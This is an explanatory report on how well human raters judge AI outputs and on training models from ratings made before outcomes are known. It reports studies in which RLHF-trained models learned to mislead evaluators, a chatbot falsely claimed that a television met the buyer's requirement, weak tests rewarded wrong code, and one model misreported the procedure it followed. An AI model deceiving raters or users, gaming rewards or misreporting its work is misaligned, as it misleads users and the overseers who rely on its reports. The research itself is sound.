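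Suppose an expert with these rates checks 100 scores, 10 of which are wrong. The expert will object to about 13 scores, only about four of which are wrong, and will accept about six wrong scores. Without learning the right answers, the expert can't discover that most of the objections are mistaken.

The study probably makes the task look easier than it usually is, because the researchers warned the experts that the AI could be wrong and left out errors that required outside knowledge to detect. One researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which could have favored the AI. However, the experts told planted errors from correct scores about as well when Dong and colleagues used references based only on the experts' original ratings.

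### Misjudging one's own speed

People may not be able to tell whether an AI tool helped them, even when they did the work themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial run for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and after finishing they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

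The developers had themselves recorded the working times that proved them wrong. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so like Einhorn and Hogarth's waiter, they never saw how the alternative would have turned out. The slowdown showed up only when the researchers compared average times across many tasks, which is a kind of performance feedback.

The slowdown finding itself is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (plausible range 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

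METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The researchers' own feedback was therefore selective, since they could not observe many of the tasks on which AI might have helped most.

The developers may still have had some sense of where AI helped, even if they misjudged how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the second trial and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

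In a separate survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that its staff adjusted their answers because they knew about the first trial. They may also have adjusted too far, like the calibration researchers who became underconfident in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's test, or they may do work for which AI is less useful. Nobody measured the respondents' actual gains, so the survey can't show which explanation is right.

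### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

A company that doesn't know the right answer can still compare raters with one another. Like gold answers set by majority vote, this works badly for flaws that most raters miss. Suppose each rater independently has a 30% chance of spotting a flaw in a chatbot's reply. The chance that at least two out of three raters spot it is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

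If a fourth rater spots the flaw and the company scores that rater against the majority of these three, it will mark the correct answer wrong 78.4% of the time, and more often if it takes the majority of a larger group.

| Chance that each rater spots the flaw | Chance that three others outvote a rater who spots it | Chance that seven others outvote that rater |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
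| 30% | 78.4% | 87.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 21.6% | 12.6% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

(If the rater's own vote counts as one of the three, only one of the other two has to spot the flaw. At 30%, the rater is then in the minority 49% of the time.)

Agreement scores can reveal careless raters and unclear instructions when flaws are easy to spot. But a rater who trusts the scores will learn to stop reporting subtle flaws. The rater's stated confidence could even become well calibrated in a misleading sense, matching the chance that other raters will agree rather than the chance of being right.

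The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but they often make the same ones. One video in the EduPanel study wrongly taught that cells copy their DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells copy it before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, although the AI judge detected the error. Scoring raters by their agreement with the panel would have penalized another expert who recognized the mistake.

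Something similar can happen when one reviewer checks another's work. A business specialist told CWA that a reviewer without a business background had marked down their response. Managers did not handle such appeals properly and instead advised workers to raise their average by completing more good tasks.

Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. After the experts in the EduPanel study read the AI judge's comments, their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues treat this as evidence that the AI helped the experts rate more consistently, and it may have. But people who have just read the same comments will tend to agree more even if the comments are wrong. The experts' average error also fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points when measured against reference scores set with the AI's help, but it fell by just 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against references based only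 on the experts' own ratings.

Low agreement is also hard to interpret. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. They first spent 90 minutes practicing together and discussing their differences, then scored the responses on eight qualities, including empathy and likelihood of harm. Their inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. Researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor.

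The three psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. Their scores for these responses were typically 0.60 points from the average of the three, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The difference is small, but the ratings were least consistent where a bad response could do the most damage. Because the patients were invented, no outcome could show which psychiatrist was right. With only three raters, one person's unusual standards could also lower the reliability figures considerably.

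### New models change the warning signs

Raters of AI outputs often can't reuse what they have learned, because companies keep replacing the models. A rater may learn that one model often gets numbers wrong or gives too much praise, then find that the next makes different mistakes. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can still use what they learned last winter, because the signs of rain don't change much.

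Dong and colleagues found that some of their AI judge's errors depended on which model it ran on. With Google's Gemini, its scores for qualities that depended on the picture were 0.67 points too high on average, compared with 0.06 points with a GPT model from OpenAI. A teacher who had learned to mark down the first judge's visual scores would have made the second judge's less accurate by doing the same. The teacher's experience would still have helped with factual accuracy, which both versions scored too high.

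The same statement can also be more reliable from one model than from another. In one of Shin's tasks, the user asked the model to read three sources individually before comparing them. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the procedure every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Someone who had learned from using Claude to trust a model's account of its own work would be badly misled by Gemini.

The psychiatrists' disagreements also varied by model. Their ratings of how clearly a response explained the AI's limits differed most for GPT-5, while their ratings of empathy differed most for Grok-4. These figures measure disagreement rather than error, but Jafari and colleagues reasonably conclude that raters' reliability on one model may not carry over to another.

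Slow feedback makes the problem worse. If it takes a year to find out whether a piece of advice was good, the rater may learn the result after the company has withdrawn the model that gave it. In Hogarth's terms, the rater learned in one setting and now has to work in another. This can happen within months. A developer who drew the right lesson from METR's first trial would probably have been too pessimistic about the tools available when the second began a few months later.

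Raters' assignments change as well. One worker told CWA that she had become good at checking a language model's accuracy, tone and grammar, and then her employer began giving her unrelated tasks every day. If people learn calibration from related cases, as Keren believes, the worker would probably have to learn it again for each new kind of task.

Raters' methods of checking should stay useful for longer than their impressions of what an error looks like. Raters who look up a date will catch a false one whichever model produced it, but those who rely on awkward phrasing as a sign of error will do worse as models become more fluent. Companies could find out which skills carry over by testing the same raters on gold items from each new model.

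### Ratings that have no right answer

Some ratings record a preference, such as which of two replies a rater likes better. The rater can be careless or inconsistent, but no later event can prove the preference wrong, so outcome feedback cannot correct it. A rater who learns that most people chose the other reply learns only that their taste is unusual.

The psychiatrists' largest disagreement was partly of this kind. One gave a high score for explaining the AI's limits only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4 out of 5, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. They wanted different things, so more feedback would not have shown either to be mistaken, and an average score of 3 would have represented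 neither view.

A company can settle such a question by choosing a standard. If its instructions require an explicit reminder, raters can be right or wrong about whether a response contains one. But having a standard doesn't show that the standard is good, and a company can easily forget that it made a choice. A former worker told CWA that the projects were "subjective but they like to say it is objective."

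When raters choose between two AI replies, they are often predicting what someone else would prefer. OpenAI's contractors judge replies on behalf of the people who wrote the prompts, so they can be wrong about what those people wanted. A company could ask raters for the probability that a typical user would prefer the first reply, then collect users' own choices for a sample of pairs. It could then draw a calibration curve even for a matter of taste, although the curve would show only how well raters predict what users like, which may differ from what helps them.

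The psychiatrists' rating form included both kinds of question. The likelihood of harm is a forecast, which researchers could in principle compare with what happens to real users, though the effects of one reply would be hard to isolate. How prominently an AI system should explain its limits is partly a matter of values. Companies that separate the two kinds can look for outcomes to check the forecasts against, and can openly choose a standard for questions that have no such outcomes.

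## Training AI on ratings made before the outcome is known

A rater who scores a chatbot's shopping advice before anyone has used the product is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's own words can change that prediction. Wrong predictions matter more once a company trains a model on them, because training then rewards any false claim the rater believes, as well as good advice. Unlike weather forecasters, whose errors don't affect the weather, raters who overrate confident answers will soon see more of them.

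Random mistakes do little harm because they mostly cancel out over thousands of ratings. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites research in which training worked almost as well with random errors in up to 15% of automatic checks. But mistakes that recur whenever a certain kind of reply appears don't cancel out, so training consistently rewards that kind of reply. This happens with flaws that most raters miss.

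### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

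The 35 people who judged the reading task had three minutes per question, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Correct judgments earned higher pay. Everyone first did ten warm-up items, which the researchers used to remove careless or overly trusting evaluators. The researchers don't mention telling evaluators which of their judgments were right, although evaluators may have gotten a rough idea from their pay.

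| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

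The share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved (the false-positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and by 18.3 points in programming, although the models had barely become more accurate. In the first reading experiment, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

Evaluators put in as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluator wrote. Evaluators usually wrote only a few simple tests, much like the two used to determine the reward in training.

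The evaluators also said how confident they were, but the pay scheme rewarded overconfidence, so their stated confidence can't be used to measure calibration. In programming, a judgment made with 100% confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. One made with 75% confidence paid $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" paid $2. Someone with a 50% chance of being right would expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from answering "unsure". Under the Brier score, they would do best to say 50%.

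### The critique and what remains

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of this result to bugs in the training code. For the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that more than 85% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model's input did not include the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

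They corrected the one experiment of the three that used general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose during training to about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, and they found no sign that the model was learning to mislead. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The effect therefore seems to depend on details of the setup.

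Wen and his coauthors replied that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because a busy rater can't check a long article either. This is a reasonable defense of the reward model, but a weaker defense of cutting the passage for the model that had to answer, since a model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better for a guess. They point out, however, that common training software makes the same kind of cut.

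Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the evaluation with people or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but question how often ordinary training produces models that do so. The original study therefore supports a narrower claim than its title makes. People did approve more wrong answers after this training, so a reward that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones can produce a model that fools human evaluators. But the figures of 24.1 and 18.3 points are poor estimates of what a well-run company should expect.

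### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues studied a case in which the chatbot knows the truth but the customer doesn't. They distinguish two ways of valuing a piece of advice:

foresight value = expected usefulness, given what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected usefulness, given a separate model of the world

The chatbot can change the foresight value just by changing what the person believes, but it can't change the hindsight value this way if the separate model never sees the conversation.

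In the main task, a customer chooses among three products and has one firm requirement. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, but the customer has to ask about them. In one example, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and would like to pay as little as possible. Television A costs $1,860 and television C costs $1,438, and both have 8K resolution. Television B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give the resolution.

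Utility measures how well the customer did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying one that meets it scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that television B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended television C to another customer, who bought that one. Both customers believed they had bought the cheapest suitable television, so both expected a utility of 1, and their ratings at that point would not differ. If B turns out not to have 8K resolution, the first customer's utility is −1.

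To train the chatbots, Liang and colleagues had a larger language model play the customer, simulate what happened after the purchase and judge which of two conversations was better. For some chatbots it judged right after the purchase decision, and for others only after being told whether the product met the requirement. The table gives results for the smaller of the two chatbots they trained, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

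| What the judge knew in training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Also the outcome, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Also the outcome, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. Since no purchase can score below −1, an average utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their one requirement. The same happened when the chatbots recommended restaurants and courses. In a related experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of responses got the top rating after RLHF. Empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements all became more common in a shopping test.

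### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could keep or return it, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
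| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received practically the same first ratings, so a company that relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating had no detectable correlation with utility.

This is good evidence that early ratings can miss a large difference in quality, but the setting was artificial. Participants worked from an assigned requirement rather than their own, chose among prepared questions and spent no money. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios. Each participant saw just one, so the study can't show whether learning the outcome would have made anyone a better judge of the next chatbot.

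### Why an imperfect simulator can still help

A simulator can make many mistakes and still rate better advice higher on average. Suppose it reports the wrong outcome 20% of the time, whatever the chatbot said. A suitable television will look suitable in 80% of simulations, and an unsuitable one in 20%. The gap is 60 points instead of the 100 an error-free simulator would give, but honest advice still gets higher ratings. A rater who believes everything the chatbot says will see no difference between the two televisions. The last row of the training results is consistent with a simulator being useful despite its errors, since a much weaker simulator still produced positive utility.

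The argument works only if the simulator's errors are unrelated to the chatbot's behavior. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator stops the chatbot's words from biasing the simulated results directly, but the chatbot still influences what the customer buys. If the simulator always overrates one brand, training will reward the chatbot for steering customers to that brand, and the error will be as persistent as a rater's.

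Simulated feedback can be selective too. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. The judge in training had learned whether the chosen product was suitable but not what the others offered, so it couldn't penalize the chatbot for hiding a better deal. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that revealed everything, which brought satisfaction and utility closer together.

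A simulation also has to stop at some point. The theory assumes that later consequences count for less, so the possible error from stopping early shrinks with each additional step. If each month counts 90% as much as the one before, a 13-month simulation still omits about a quarter of the total weight. That omission hardly matters for advice about buying a television, but it could matter for advice about a career.

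The judges in training were also simulated. To check them, Liang and colleagues had 30 people evaluate each of ten scenarios, and the model's preference matched the majority's every time. Ten matches are weak evidence, since a judge that agreed with the majority 75% of the time would still match it on all ten about 6% of the time. The chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024. More capable models could simulate outcomes better, but could also find a simulator's weaknesses more easily.

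### Four ways to supply the missing outcome

| Source of the outcome | Tasks it suits | New error it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Code, mathematics, procedures that leave a log | Wrong work passes or correct work fails |
| Delayed ratings and outcomes | Forecasts, purchases and plans that someone can follow up | People don't reply, or never notice that they were misled |
| Simulated consequences | Advice with effects that a model can predict | The simulator is wrong about certain choices or omits rare harms |
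| Expert answers withheld from the rater | Questions that experts can settle with more time or information | Experts are wrong, or a correct answer hides bad reasoning |

Automatic checks are the fastest of these, but they are less reliable than they look. Zhang cites an audit of two collections of programming tasks, which found that the checks for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Rejecting correct solutions may be more common. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks with two leading AI models and concluded that the tests for 1,091 of them (48%) rejected a correct alternative fix. Both models confirmed 963 of these.

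To measure how much harm weak tests do, Zhang trained the same small models on the same tasks, once with about three tests per task and once with about a hundred different ones. In the main experiment, about half of the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set were really wrong. Yet models trained on the weak tests did only 0.2 percentage points worse on new problems, and a loss of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. The weak tests seem to have rewarded mistakes that the models already made, without causing more of them. This shows that even persistent errors don't always spread, at least in models this small and over only 400 training steps.

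Delayed ratings cover many more tasks. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who had set goals with a chatbot were more willing to recommend the experience than a control group, by 0.86 standard deviations. Two weeks later, the difference had fallen to 0.32. A company that used only the first rating would have overestimated how much people valued the chatbot later, though the second rating may partly reflect fading memories.

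Waiting longer to collect a rating doesn't help if the user never discovers that the advice was bad. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got more approval than average. Approval was well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's words or judgments in ways that didn't fit their own values. But approval was still above average where users had adopted false beliefs, and most of these users showed no regret.

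The low ratings result partly from the method, because the researchers identified many of those cases by the regret users expressed. The study also can't show how the same users would have rated better replies. Sharma and colleagues also used a reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best of up to 32 replies. The share of risky replies hardly changed, so users' approval of risky conversations doesn't necessarily carry over in full to a model's training.

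A company training a model to make forecasts can wait to see what happens before rewarding it. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that stores a model's prediction and fills in the reward once the event resolves. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, avoided the wait by using 5,120 questions about events that had already happened, while showing the model only news from before each event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to what happened, so a failed 99% forecast receives almost four times the penalty of a failed 70% forecast.

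On 293 separate questions written by people, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247, barely better than Judge C's 0.25, to 0.179. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from about 22 percentage points to 10. Outcome feedback can greatly improve a language model's calibration when it covers thousands of cases and a good scoring rule turns each outcome into a reward. The result doesn't show that human raters would learn as much from the same outcomes.

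The forecasts couldn't affect these events, and the AI system that looked up the outcomes wasn't given the forecasts, so the model couldn't earn reward by persuasion. But Turtel and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions and dropped any whose answer the system couldn't establish with high confidence. A model trained this way gets no feedback on events whose outcomes stay ambiguous, which may be the ones where people most need a calibrated forecast.

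Simulated outcomes can be used when real ones would take too long to observe, but success in a simulation may not carry over to the real task. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) tested AI agents on household tasks in a text-based game. When a language model simulated the game, agents succeeded 97% of the time, but only 3% succeeded when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game. The simulator had produced false events and kept its later output consistent with them. With a second simulator, built to preserve the game's rules, agents succeeded less often in simulation (88%) but far more often in the real game (85%).

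Using several simulators doesn't fully solve this, because models from different companies may share the same biases, as *MIMESIS* (2026) warns about simulated users. Majority votes have the same problem when raters miss the same flaw.

Expert answers are useful for questions that are hard to answer in a rater's three minutes but not in an afternoon. The company hides these answers from the rater and uses them to correct the reward. Wen and colleagues tested an extreme version, rewarding the model only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. The size of this difference is uncertain because the comparison used the training setup that Chandna and colleagues criticized. On the reading task, the model's explanations were often unconvincing even when its answers were right,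 because it had not been rewarded for explaining well.

A response with a correct final answer can also contain mistakes. In *ContextRL* (2026), human checkers examined a sample of responses that had earned credit but seemed faulty, and confirmed reasoning errors or invented details in 95.8% of them. AI graders caught more of these responses when they had reference material beyond the final answer. A company could therefore check responses better if its experts wrote down their reasoning as well as their answers, but it would have to pay more for that work.

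A company can combine these sources by using a cheap one for most cases and real outcomes for a random sample. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) recommends regularly checking simulators against real records. A shop could follow up with 500 randomly chosen customers and compare them with its simulated ones. If 80% of simulated customers kept what they bought but only 70% of real ones did, the gap would be about five times the typical sampling error. But a sample of this size can easily miss rare disasters. If bad advice seriously harms one customer in a thousand, there is about a 61% chance that the sample will include none of the harmed customers.
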